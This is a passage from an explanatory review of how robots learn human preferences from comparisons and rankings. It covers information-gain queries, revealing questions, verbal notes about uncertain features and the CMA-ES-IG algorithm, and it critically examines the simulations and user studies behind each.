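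The note made the queries easier to answer (p = .002), reduced workload (p = .002) and improved the learned reward function (p < .001). Merker and colleagues also varied the robot's starting belief so that information gain would concentrate on the neglected feature. This improved learning too but had no effect on workload (p = .985). At least in this study, people's effort depended on knowing what to look at.

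Even so, participants did not significantly prefer the conditions with the note (p = .231). One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. In the simulations, directing attention to a single unclear feature helped at first but later made the learned reward worse, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. The researchers supplied the correct feature each time, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot draws attention to the wrong one.

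### How many options to show

Bıyık and colleagues showed two trajectories at a time, although their formulas work for any number. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on robot reward learning, extends pairwise comparisons to picking a favorite from a larger set. This does little to increase the information gained per trajectory watched. Picking the best of three yields at most 1.6 bits, or .53 per trajectory, compared with .5 for a pair. With eight options, the maximum falls to .38 bits per trajectory. A full ranking can yield more, up to .86 bits per trajectory for three options and 1.6 for six.

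Larger queries are also harder to select. A collection of 1,000 handovers, like the one Dennler and colleagues used to learn features, contains about 500,000 pairs but 166 million sets of three.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested larger groups of behaviors with expert users. In sessions with 21 minutes of feedback, the groupwise interface produced policies with an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairwise comparison. It did better in seven of ten sessions, which could easily happen by chance. The interface also let users explore the behaviors and find comparisons themselves, so the larger groups may not be the reason for the higher average. Experts may handle a crowded display better than people who have never taught a robot.

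### What answer times and errors reveal

Recent work on preference learning uses how long people take to choose, as well as which option they choose. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the more someone prefers one option to the other, the faster they should choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds that collecting these times takes almost no extra effort and doesn't disrupt the person's experience.

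According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), response times help most when people have strong preferences. People then choose the same option almost every time, so their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is, but how quickly they choose may still reveal it.

Applying this to robots would take some care. A person may decide two seconds into a nine-second handover, and the total time also includes replaying motions and dragging them into order. A quick answer could reflect a strong preference or inattention.

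Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot behavior, with each clip's total reward shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some ambiguous pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a motion that scored well could still look clumsy or indirect. A simulation would count these choices as errors, but they may have accurately reflected what the volunteers liked. If the reward function had no feature for clumsiness, an easier question would not have changed their answers.

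## Letting people see what the robot has learned

A question that is easy to answer can still mislead the person about what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues describe an arm that puts away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers to stack them, but not how high to carry them. Choosing questions by information gain favors a pair of trajectories that differ a lot in height, such as one that stays near the table and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and so never stacks them. The robot learns about height from the person's choice. But a person who has just watched the arm fail to stack a dish may conclude that it hasn't learned to stack, and go on teaching it something it has already learned.

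If both trajectories stacked the dishes and differed only in height, the person could work out that the robot had only the height left to learn. Habibian and colleagues call this a revealing question, and they have the robot choose questions based partly on what people can infer from them.

### What people can infer from a question

The method needs a short description of what the robot has learned. For each plausible set of preference weights, the algorithm finds the best trajectory and records its features. The mean of each feature describes what the robot would do, on average, if teaching stopped now. The standard deviation is large for features the robot is still unsure about. In the dishes example, stacking distance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, and height has a mean of .5 and a standard deviation of .3.

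The method also needs a model of how people interpret questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the trajectories in a question to resemble what the robot has learned. The algorithm calculates the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the trajectories in the question, and then

P(question, given what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−D²),

where D is the distance between the question's numbers and the robot's.

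Suppose both trajectories stack the dishes, at heights of .2 and .8. The question's numbers match the robot's exactly, so D is 0 and the expression equals 1. If the higher trajectory instead misses the stack by 1, the mean and standard deviation of stacking distance both rise to .5, and the expression falls to .61.

Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the robot has learned to stack and that it is unsure about both stacking and height. If we ignore differences in the normalizing constants, one question in which both trajectories stack raises the person's belief that the robot has learned to stack to 62 percent, and three such questions raise it to 82 percent. If one trajectory misses the stack in each of the three questions instead, the belief falls to 18 percent, even though the robot has learned to stack.

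The model assumes that people consider only the last few questions. Simulated people who remembered only one question never improved their idea of what the robot had learned, but those who remembered three did.

### From gathering information to revealing it

The algorithm picks the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ × (the person's predicted belief in what the robot has actually learned).

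The robot chooses questions only for information gain when λ is 0, and only to reveal what it has learned when λ is very large. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ at 1.

The balance shifts during teaching even though λ stays the same. At first the robot knows little, so a good question can provide a lot of information. Each answer leaves less to learn, so the information gain of every available question shrinks toward 0. The second term doesn't shrink, so eventually the choice of question depends on it alone. Habibian and colleagues prove this for people whose preferences are fixed and whose answers always match those preferences.

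By then the robot's standard deviations are close to 0 as well, and the most revealing question is a pair of nearly identical trajectories that both show the learned behavior. Identical options were a flaw under volume removal, but here they let the person see what the robot has learned. In the journal version, Habibian and colleagues add that a confident robot can still be wrong, because the person answered some questions incorrectly or changed their mind, and that revealing questions can show the person what the robot has concluded. The person may then notice the mistake, but can't easily correct it by choosing between two trajectories that both repeat it.

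Habibian and colleagues simulated 100 people answering 20 questions in each of two environments, a robot arm and a car. With the combined score, the robot learned as fast as with information gain alone, and the simulated people understood it as well as they did with purely revealing questions. They understood the robot no better with purely informative questions than with random ones, and the robot learned no faster from purely revealing questions than from random ones. The simulated people interpreted questions using the same model that the algorithm used to choose them, so the simulations could not show whether real people interpret questions that way.

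### Can people read the questions?

Habibian and colleagues tested this with 50 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants watched videos of an arm moving across a table and learned that three things might matter: the arm's height, its distance from a ball and whether it ended above a bowl. They saw six sets of three purely revealing questions. After each set, they rated how well the robot knew each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

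When the robot was unsure only about height, participants rated it 1.96 points more confident about the ball and 1.44 points more confident about the bowl than about height. When it was unsure about both height and the ball, they rated it 1.35 points more confident about the bowl than about height, and 1.40 points more confident about the bowl than about the ball. All these differences were significant (p < .001).

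So people can draw the right conclusion from the trajectories alone, at least if they know which three preferences to consider. But these participants only watched the trajectories, without also having to choose one, and they saw no informative questions for comparison.

Another 50 online participants saw questions that varied height and distance from the ball either together or one at a time. How well they could tell what the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the two types of question (F(1, 49) = 0.20, p = .66). Habibian and colleagues expect that varying everything at once would stop working with more preferences, and three preferences is very few for a household task.

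### Teaching a Fetch arm

Ten people then taught a real Fetch arm to stack dishes, mark a target on a table and sort objects onto shelves. They taught each task twice, once with eight questions chosen for information gain alone and once with eight chosen using the combined score, without knowing which was which.

Participants found the combined questions easier to answer (F = 11.12, p < .01), more revealing of what the robot had learned, and better focused on specific parts of the task. The preprint reports F values of 27.81 and 10.55 for the last two results, but the two values are swapped between its text and its table. Both results have p < .01 either way.

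Those p-values are probably too small. The tests have 78 error degrees of freedom, while a comparison of two methods within ten people has 9. The analysis appears to have counted several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people.

Participants' ratings of the final trajectory the robot learned did not differ significantly (p = .233), and Habibian and colleagues conclude that the robot learned as efficiently with the combined questions. But ten people are too few to rule out a modest loss of efficiency, and different sets of weights can produce the same final trajectory. The simulations are better evidence because the true weights were known.

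As an objective measure, Habibian and colleagues calculated how far the features of each question's trajectories were from those of the learned trajectory. With the combined score, this distance shrank during teaching, while purely informative questions often stayed far from the learned behavior. This confirms that the algorithm works as designed on a real arm. Evidence that it benefits people has to come from their ratings or from what they do with their better understanding.

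### Deciding when the robot is ready

A second study with ten new participants looked at two such uses: finding a gap in the robot's knowledge and deciding when to stop teaching.

Habibian and colleagues modified the sorting task so that the robot could learn which shelf to use and how far back to place a cup, but never which cup to pick up. After twelve questions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had learned each preference. With purely informative questions, they were unsure about all three, including the two it had learned. With the combined questions, they recognized that it had learned the shelf and the distance but not the cup (p < .001).

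Only the stacking task let people deploy the robot after any question. When the questions were purely informative, people answered all twelve allowed, although the robot had usually learned the task after two to four. With the combined questions, they deployed it after about six.

This is the most practical result in the paper, because every owner of such a robot would have to decide when to stop teaching it. The combined questions saved people about six answers, and possibly more, since the others might have continued longer without the limit. People still answered two to four questions after the robot was ready. Some of that delay is unavoidable if they need to see the learned behavior a few times before trusting it.

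The stacking study doesn't show whether people would hold back a robot that had confidently learned the wrong thing. The missing-cup case comes closer to testing this, but the robot stayed uncertain, so its questions could keep showing different cups. A robot that had settled on the wrong cup would show that cup in both trajectories. Its owner might notice the mistake or might take the consistency as a sign that the robot was ready.

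Habibian and colleagues also did not compare revealing questions with a simpler solution, such as playing back the best trajectory after every few answers. Playback would show people what the robot had learned, and the questions in between could be chosen purely to inform the robot.

Some participants were unsure whether to judge the carrying height or the stacking. When a revealing question varies both, people can see that the robot is unsure about both, but not which one to answer about. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to go by whichever mattered more to them. Their working hypothesis afterward was that a question can vary several features when it is meant to reveal what the robot has learned, but should vary only one when it is meant to gather information. Questions chosen with the combined score are meant to serve both purposes.

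### Naming the feature

A robot can also state in words what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues gave each set of comparisons a note naming the feature the robot was unsure about. The robot had already learned from demonstrations, but the demonstrator had neglected one feature, such as the coffee cup's distance from a laptop, so the robot's belief about that feature's weight was misleading.

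Merker and colleagues varied both the note and the robot's starting belief, or prior. With an uninformed prior, the robot used everything the demonstrations implied, while with an informed prior it discarded what they implied about the neglected feature. All 12 participants tried each prior with and without the note, for four conditions in total.

Before each condition, the researchers told participants that the robot should keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. Participants then answered ten queries about a robot whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten about one whose demonstrations had neglected the person. They saw simulated clips because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm would be unsafe. Filtering out the unsafe trajectories would have hidden the bad behavior that people need to reject for the robot to learn.

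| Condition | Learned reward compared with the top row | Mean NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior, no note | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior, no note | Higher (p = .003) | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Uninformed prior, note | Higher (p = .001) | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior, note | Higher (p < .001) | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The benefits of the note alone and the informed prior alone did not differ significantly (p = .976). Together they improved the learned reward by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = .002). The differences in preference rank were not significant.

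Besides making the queries easier to answer, the note made their purpose easier to understand (p = .026). It had no significant effect on the "expression" scale (p = .113), which was meant to measure whether people felt able to convey what the robot needed to learn. However, the scale may not have measured that feeling, because its two statements are about whether the queries covered important parts of the task and whether they were wasted on unimportant things.

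In Merker and colleagues' method, the note directs people's attention and also changes how the algorithm chooses pairs and interprets answers. The algorithm assumes that a person who has read the note judges only the named feature, so it picks pairs that differ in that feature and treats the answer as evidence about that feature alone. Any of these changes could have improved the learned reward, and the choice of pairs could also have made the queries easier. The study doesn't separate their effects. The assumption will also make the robot learn the wrong preferences if people don't follow the note. Someone still balancing all four aims might prefer a trajectory because the cup stays upright, and the algorithm would attribute the choice to the laptop.

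The same team's earlier study of demonstrations shows how much this assumption can matter. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand to correct what it had learned. Before the demonstrations, the arm either gave no guidance, performed the best trajectory according to what it had learned so far, or explained which feature it was uncertain about. An experimenter read the prompts aloud.

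After an explanation, the corrections improved the learned reward by .021 on a normalized scale. In the other two conditions they made it slightly worse, by .018 without guidance and .016 after a performance. But only the demonstrations that followed an explanation were weighted toward the neglected feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ .183). Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by .017, so much of the benefit came from how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues argue that only an explanation justifies the weighting, because without one there is no reason to assume that people attended to the feature.

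Unlike the note in the comparison study, the explanation did not significantly reduce workload (p = .480). Merker and colleagues suggest this is because people had to move the same heavy arm through the same task whatever they were thinking about. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the arm's current best trajectory, and two preferred no guidance.

People who watched the arm's trajectory often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. This is evidence against using simple playback to find gaps in the robot's learning, though people liked having a concrete path to correct. The online participants in Habibian and colleagues' survey did better, but they saw several trajectories chosen to expose the gap.

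Explanations in words can be ambiguous. When participants were told that the arm was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some moved it as far from the laptop as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than they had without the explanation. Verbal explanations also require features that people can name, as do the feature questions of Basu and colleagues. Without such features, a robot could only show its uncertainty through trajectories.

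### Correcting an outdated idea of the robot

The largest of these experiments had 101 online participants. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) had the person, instead of the robot, build each pair of examples and mark the better one for the robot to learn from. A robot that chooses its own pairs can expect at most one bit of information from each answer. A person who knows the goal can do better by picking a pair that rules out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but only if they know what the robot has already learned.

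Participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. A picture showed them the correct arrangement. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see, so their idea of what the robot knew kept going out of date. In one condition, they got no help. In another, each of their turns began with a pair of arrangements that summarized the robot's current belief. In the third, the robot modeled what the participant thought it knew and showed the pair that would correct the most errors in that belief. This is the "ToM-2" of the title, short for second-order theory of mind. For example, if the robot showed that it had learned to put the cup to the right of the plate, the participant could next teach it that the cup also belonged behind the plate.

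The personalized statements led to a higher final alignment score than either no statements (p = .006) or summaries (p = .018). Both effects were small. The larger, compared with no statements, was a standardized difference of .30, which means that about 62 in 100 people would do better with the personalized statements than with none, if the differences between conditions follow a normal distribution.

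Because the final score also depends on the co-teacher's lessons, Mirenzi and Admoni measured how much regret the participants' own lessons removed. On that measure, the personalized statements still beat no statements (p = .038) but not summaries (p = .476). Modeling what people think may therefore improve their teaching little more than showing them what the robot believes.

Participants also had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." before they could continue, which made them pay attention to each statement. People at home could skip this step. Mirenzi and Admoni also asked participants to rate mental demand and the clarity of the statements, but they report results only for the robot's learning, so it is unclear whether the small improvement was worth the extra reading.

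## Choosing options that are distinct and improve: the CMA-ES-IG algorithm

When nobody can name the features, Dennler and colleagues look for improvement in the behaviors the robot shows as another sign that teaching is progressing. The behaviors don't improve if the robot chooses its queries purely for information gain.

### Why information gain keeps returning to mediocre behavior

Suppose we rescale the handover example so that medium speed and medium clearance are both 0, and all possible handovers lie within a circle of radius 1 around that point. The person cares only about clearance, so each handover's reward equals its clearance. The best handover scores 1 and the worst −1.

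Information gain is highest for questions whose answers are hard for the robot to predict and easy for the person to give. Under the model of noisy choice, a ranking is hardest to predict when the robot's estimate gives every option the same reward. Once the robot has correctly learned that only clearance matters, such options all have the same clearance, so they lie on a horizontal line across the circle. Because the robot is never quite sure of the weights, it expects the most confident answers when the options on that line are far apart. The longest horizontal line runs through the center of the circle, so the robot compares its slowest handover with its fastest, both at medium clearance. Both have a reward of 0 and differ only in speed, which this person doesn't care about.

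The table shows the robot's progress up to that point. The robot's estimate and the person's true weights are both vectors, and the angle between them shrinks as the robot learns.

| Angle between estimate and truth | Cosine similarity | Reward of the better option | Reward of the worse option | Chance that the person picks the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | −1 | 88 percent |
| 30° | .87 | .5 | −.5 | 73 percent |
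| 10° | .98 | .17 | −.17 | 59 percent |

The average reward is 0 in every row, so query quality never rises, and the best option shown gets worse. Someone who has taught the robot well no longer sees the wide, careful arcs of the first queries, and also finds it harder to choose because the remaining options are almost equally good.

Two handovers with a clearance of .8 would also tie, and they could still differ by 1.2 in speed, compared with 2 at the center. Maximizing information gain selects the wider gap because the formula does not reward good behavior.

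Dennler and colleagues derive the result for any number of features, with a ball in place of the circle. The argument depends on this shape, because if the best handovers varied more in speed than the mediocre ones, the longest line would not run through the middle. But in their simulations with less regular sets of behaviors, the information-gain queries also had an average reward between .00 and .01.

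### How CMA-ES searches

CMA-ES doesn't have this problem because the cloud it draws candidates from moves toward whatever the person ranks highly. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the rule for drawing a candidate as

candidate = m + σ × (a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix C).

Here m is the center of the cloud, σ is its overall size (the step size), and C describes its shape, such as whether it is round or stretched in some direction. The algorithm updates all three after each ranking.

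The new center is a weighted average of the top-ranked half of the candidates. With four options, Hansen's default weights come to about .80 for the best and .20 for the second, and the other two have no influence on the center. With three options, the favorite gets all the weight, so the center jumps straight to it. (The weight of .69 in the formula from Keselman and colleagues is the same weight before scaling.)

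The algorithm updates the cloud's shape using the steps from the old center to the candidates. It stretches the cloud along steps that led to top-ranked candidates and narrows it along steps that led to low-ranked ones. Hansen explains that the steps must start from the old center because measuring the spread of the top-ranked candidates around their own average would shrink the cloud in the direction of progress, and the search could stall too early.

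A step forward and an equal step backward stretch the cloud in the same way, so the algorithm also keeps a running sum of the center's recent moves, called the evolution path. Moves in a consistent direction make the path long and stretch the cloud that way, while moves that cancel out keep the path short. The algorithm uses a second path of this kind to set the step size, enlarging the cloud if the path is longer than expected under random rankings and shrinking it if the path is shorter.

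Hansen's default settings require more feedback than a person can give. They call for 8 candidates per round with 4 features and 14 with 32, while people in this research rank three or four. The cloud's shape also adapts slowly. By one of Hansen's rules of thumb, the algorithm accumulates most of its information about the shape over roughly n²/2 rounds, where n is the number of features. That is 8 rounds for 4 features but 512 for 32. In a session of 30 rankings with 32 features, the cloud can move and change size but will hardly change shape.

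### Why the samples become too alike

Suppose the cloud starts at the center of the circle with a standard deviation of .5, and CMA-ES draws four handovers with (clearance, speed) values of (.5, −.1), (.4, .1), (−.2, .5) and (−.6, −.3). The first two are nearly the same motion, so under the choice model the person has only a 52 percent chance of putting them in the right order.

A mistake here does little harm to the search. The center moves to a clearance of .48 if the person ranks all four handovers correctly, and to .42 if they swap the top two. But the swap wastes a comparison, because the robot learns almost nothing about the weights from the order of two near-identical handovers.

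The harm grows as the search continues. Dennler and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that CMA-ES samples from narrower regions after each round. Once all the candidates look alike, the user's ranking of them is close to random, and the center of the search drifts instead of improving.

### CMA-ES-IG step by step

CMA-ES-IG keeps the moving cloud and changes how the robot picks options from it. In the 2025 version, each round has six steps:

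1. Draw many samples from the current cloud.
2. Divide them into as many clusters as the query has options. The algorithm for this, K-means, assigns each sample to the nearest cluster center, moves each center to the average of its samples, and repeats until the centers settle.
3. Show the person the trajectories at the cluster centers.
4. Have the person rank them.
5. Use the ranking to update the belief about the preference weights.
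6. Use the same ranking to update the cloud, as in CMA-ES.

With the cloud from the example and four clusters, the centers form a square around the middle of the circle. Its orientation is arbitrary, and one possible result is this:

| Option | Speed | Clearance, which is also the reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −.19 | .53 | 1 |
| B | .53 | .19 | 2 |
| C | −.53 | −.19 | 3 |
| D | .19 | −.53 | 4 |

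The new center is .80 × A + .20 × B, which has a speed of about −.05 and a clearance of .46. If the cloud keeps its size, the next four options will have an average reward of about .46, up from 0. If the robot initially believed the person was equally likely to care only about clearance or only about speed, the ranking also updates that belief to about 78 to 22 in favor of clearance.

Clustering mainly prevents near-duplicates. If the robot draws three options at random from a round cloud with two features, the two most similar are on average about 1 standard deviation apart. If it uses three cluster centers instead, each pair is about 1.8 standard deviations apart, but the average distance between options hardly changes.

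But the options can't spread beyond the cloud. If the step size in the example fell from .5 to .05, the clearances of A and B would differ by only .03, and the person would have a 51 percent chance of ordering them correctly. Clustering also spreads the options over all the features, including ones the person doesn't care about. If the square's sides had been level, the two top options would have had the same clearance, and the person would have had no reason to prefer either, even though they were easy to tell apart.

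Despite its name, the 2025 algorithm does not calculate information gain. Step 2 uses only the samples, so the robot's belief about the weights does not affect which trajectories it shows. The robot uses that belief to predict which trajectories the person will like.

The 2024 paper instead defines the query in the second step as the set of samples with the highest information gain under the current belief. Searching all possible sets would take too long, so Dennler and colleagues approximate the best one with medoids, the most central sample in each cluster. Like K-means, this shortcut ignores the belief. In practice, the two differ in that a medoid is one of the samples, while a K-means center is an average of several. This difference mattered even less with the real robots, because the software replaced each chosen point with the closest trajectory in a stored collection.

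### Accuracy and query quality in simulation

Dennler and colleagues compared information gain, CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG on 100 simulated people, each of whom ranked four options 30 times with each method. Each trajectory was a point in a unit ball with 4, 8, 16 or 32 features. All three methods learned the weights in the same way and differed only in the options they presented for ranking.

The table gives averages over all 30 rankings, so it favors methods that improve early. The highest value for each number of features is in bold.

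| Features | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Quality: information gain | Quality: CMA-ES | Quality: CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **.928** | .908 | .882 | .00 | .74 | **.82** |
| 8 | **.849** | .847 | .810 | .00 | .69 | **.73** |
| 16 | .606 | .692 | **.718** | .00 | .60 | **.67** |
| 32 | .374 | .457 | **.517** | .00 | .45 | **.53** |

CMA-ES-IG had significantly higher query quality than each of the other methods at every size (p < .01). Its lead over information gain follows almost directly from the design, since information gain doesn't select for good trajectories. Its lead over CMA-ES is smaller, but is better evidence that clustering helps.

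Which method learned most accurately depended on the number of features. With 4 or 8, information gain had significantly higher alignment than CMA-ES-IG. With 8, plain CMA-ES did too (p = .007), so clustering made the robot learn less accurately. With 16 and 32 features, CMA-ES-IG had higher alignment than both, although its advantage over CMA-ES with 16 was not significant (p = .075). In their later studies with people, Dennler and colleagues used 4 features for handovers and 6 for gestures. Based on the simulations, CMA-ES-IG should show people better behavior with that few features but learn their preferences somewhat less accurately.

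Regret followed the same pattern. With 4 features, it averaged .116 for information gain and .265 for CMA-ES-IG; with 32, it averaged 2.115 and 1.453. The scale of these figures is unclear, so they are useful only for comparing the methods. If rewards ran from −1 to 1, as they do when features lie in a unit ball and weights have length 1, regret could not exceed 2, yet one average is 2.115.

The main text says that information gain was not significantly better than CMA-ES with 4 or 8 features, but the appendix reports a significant difference in alignment with 4 features (p = .020). The t-values and effect sizes are also consistent with about 30 values per method instead of 100.

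The 2024 paper reports the same experiment for 8, 16 and 32 features. For 16 and 32 features, its regrets match those in the 2025 paper to three decimals for all three methods, so they probably come from the same runs and aren't a replication. For 8 features, CMA-ES-IG had lower regret than CMA-ES in the 2024 paper (.393 against .479) but higher regret in the 2025 paper (.492 against .413).

### Why the order reverses with more features

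Dennler and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same pattern in optimization generally. Methods that maintain a belief over the whole space tend to do best with fewer than about 10 dimensions, and CMA-ES becomes more competitive above that. Information gain also requires a search for the best query, which gets harder as the number of features grows. The experiment doesn't show whether the queries that maximize information gain are worse with 32 features or whether the software fails to find them.

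They attribute the advantage over plain CMA-ES to options that are easier to tell apart. This explanation is plausible with few features but doubtful with many. In 32 dimensions, two random samples from a round cloud are typically about 8 standard deviations apart, so near-duplicates are very rare. K-means centers are averages, so they lie closer to the middle of the cloud. With many samples per cluster, four centers would be only about 2 standard deviations apart, so by this measure clustering makes the options more alike.

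The shape of the test space may instead explain part of the advantage. With the default step size of .5, random samples in 32 dimensions lie about 2.8 from the center of the cloud, far outside a ball of radius 1. Scaling them down to fit would also scale down the progress the search had made. Cluster centers lie closer to the center of the cloud, so they would lose less. If so, the advantage might not carry over to spaces with a different shape.

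The initial step size made little difference. Dennler and colleagues tried ten values from 0.01 to 1.5. CMA-ES-IG tended to do better with larger step sizes and CMA-ES with smaller ones, but CMA-ES-IG kept its lead in query quality at nearly every value.

### Computing time

CMA-ES-IG needs far less computation than information gain because it replaces the search for the best query with a quick clustering step. The table gives the average time in milliseconds to generate one query.

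| Features | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 418 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 805 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 2,287 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 6,256 |

With 4 features, the person would wait less than half a second for an information-gain query, which is short compared with the time it takes to watch one handover. With 32 features, they would wait more than six seconds before every query.

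### Landing, driving, faces and voices

A ball of abstract points is an idealized test, so Dennler and colleagues also simulated people teaching four tasks that were more realistic. Each task had four features, and the methods could show only trajectories from a ready-made collection. When a method proposed a point, the software picked the trajectory closest to it.

In the lunar lander task, a spacecraft had to land between two flags, and the simulated person's preference determined its path. The features came from an untrained neural network with random weights. In the driving task, a car shared a highway with one other car, and the features came from an autoencoder trained on random driving. The two social tasks involved no movement through space. In face design, the simulated person looked for a preferred face on a screen, and the features were four randomly chosen appearance settings,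 such as eye separation or mouth size. In voice design, they looked for a preferred synthetic voice. Each speaker in the speech software is represented by 512 numbers, which the researchers compressed to four.

| Task | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Regret: information gain | Regret: CMA-ES | Regret: CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | .933 | .903 | .921 | .019 | .037 | .023 |
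| Driving | .948 | .928 | .933 | .016 | .032 | .028 |
| Face design | .960 | .943 | .946 | .005 | .016 | .015 |
| Voice design | .852 | .815 | .801 | .017 | .033 | .082 |

CMA-ES-IG again scored best on query quality in every task, averaging .63 for landing, .66 for driving, .47 for faces and .63 for voices. These averages were .08 or .09 higher than those of CMA-ES.

Information gain had been more accurate with 4 features in the first experiment, so Dennler and colleagues didn't expect CMA-ES-IG to be more accurate here. They therefore tested for non-inferiority, meaning that a method is not worse than its rival by more than a margin set in advance, which was .03 for both alignment and regret. They report that CMA-ES-IG was non-inferior on both measures in all four tasks (p < .001 for each test).

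The means in the table support this for landing, driving and faces, where CMA-ES-IG is never more than .015 worse than information gain. They don't support it for voices, where its alignment is .051 lower and its regret .065 higher, about twice the .03 margin. Its regret for voices is also .049 higher than that of CMA-ES. A method can't be shown by any valid test to be non-inferior within .03 when its observed average is .05 worse.

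The appendix gives different averages for the voice task. There, alignment is .93 for CMA-ES-IG and .94 for information gain, and regret is .03 and .01, respectively. The exact differences, .015 for alignment and .014 for regret, fall inside the margin and match the reported tests. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the voice result is unsettled.

Even where the claim of non-inferiority holds, it doesn't mean the methods performed equally well. Information gain had the highest alignment and the lowest regret in all four tasks. Dennler and colleagues chose a threshold of .03 because they reasoned that people would be unlikely to notice so small a difference, but they give no evidence from people to support it.

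They also suggest that information gain performs worse when learned features distort the space, while the two CMA-ES methods are less affected. But information gain's alignment was higher in landing, driving and face design than in the idealized ball with 4 features, where it was .928. The gap between it and CMA-ES-IG narrowed because CMA-ES-IG improved more. One possible reason is that all three methods had to choose from the same small collection, which limited how much their queries could differ.

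### The need for a ready-made collection

Dennler and colleagues name the collection as a main limitation, which has to contain behaviors that succeed at the task in many different ways. For the lunar lander, they produced one automatically with quality-diversity optimization, which searches for solutions that are both good and different from one another. Such collections are often difficult and expensive to build for a physical robot.

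The collection also limits what a person can teach. If it contains no slow handover with a wide arc, no ranking will produce one, and the robot will settle on the nearest trajectory it has. Regret doesn't measure this gap, because it compares the chosen trajectory with the best one in the collection. A sparse collection can also cancel the benefit of clustering, since two well-separated points may lead to the same stored trajectory or to two that look alike.

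The features are also specific to one task, so what a robot learns about how someone likes handovers done doesn't help it choose gestures. For each new task, an expert would have to assemble another collection of behaviors and derive features from it before a non-expert could start ranking. Dennler and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models might generate the behaviors, or that a robot might adjust its control policy directly from the rankings, without a stored collection.

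## The user study with a handover arm and a gesturing robot

Simulations cannot show whether people find a method tedious or satisfying, so Dennler and colleagues also compared CMA-ES-IG, plain CMA-ES and information gain with 14 university students. Each student used all three methods to teach a robot arm how to hand them objects and a small tabletop robot how to express emotions through gestures. This appears to be the only study in which the same people tried the same ranking methods on both a physical and a social task.

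Dennler and colleagues first described the study in November 2024, in a paper accepted to the International Symposium of Robotics Research, and described it again in their follow-up. Both papers give the same participant ages and genders, average scores and test statistics, so the follow-up describes the same study rather than a replication.

### The two robots

The arm was a six-joint Kinova JACO, a type often used by people with limited mobility. Participants taught it to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon. The other robot, Blossom, has four motors that turn, tilt and shift its head. Participants taught it to show happiness, sadness and anger. In earlier studies, members of the team had used Blossom to guide mindfulness practice and support students' study habits.

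Before the study, Dennler and colleagues prepared 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures by sampling from demonstrations, and the robots could play only those motions. Autoencoders compressed each handover to 4 features and each gesture, a sequence of 200 numbers, to 6 features.

An autoencoder learns to rebuild joint positions, which may not be what people care about. The network would place two gestures with similar joint positions close together even if they made different impressions. The same six features also had to work for all three emotions. A weighted sum is always highest at the edge of the feature space, so it could not single out the saddest gestures if they lay in the middle. The follow-up presents the study partly as a test of whether the methods still work when real preferences don't fit a weighted sum.

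The preparation fixed every handover at 9 seconds and every gesture at 5, which ruled out some preferences. The 2024 paper opens with a user who wants an item as quickly as possible. That user could not have taught this arm to deliver the cup sooner, but could at most have found a motion with a faster final approach.

### Teaching by dragging boxes

Each query appeared on a screen as three boxes, one for each robot motion. Participants clicked a box to watch the robot perform its motion, then dragged the boxes into order from worst on the left to best on the right and submitted the ranking. Dennler and colleagues showed only three motions at a time so that people could remember them all.

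The interface had two other features. Participants in a pilot study had asked for a way to return to earlier motions, so the researchers added a "Favorite" box. It held one motion, which participants could replace whenever they found a better one. A "View Predicted Best" button played the motion with the highest reward according to the robot's current estimate.

That button was available with all three methods, so participants could check what the robot had learned even with information gain, where the motions in the queries don't improve. Information gain still got the lowest score for perceived adaptation. Optional playback may not be enough to make learning visible, or few people may have used it. Neither paper reports how often participants pressed the button.

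According to the 2024 paper, participants started with one of the two robots, chosen at random. They did its three tasks in a fixed order (marker, cup, spoon for the handover arm, or happy, sad, angry for the gesturing robot), with a different method for each task. The researchers didn't tell them the names of the methods. The robot started every task knowing nothing about the person's preferences. After teaching it for five minutes, participants filled in the questionnaire on ease of use and perceived adaptation. After the third task, they ranked the three methods, then repeated the process with the other robot, for a total of 30 minutes of teaching.

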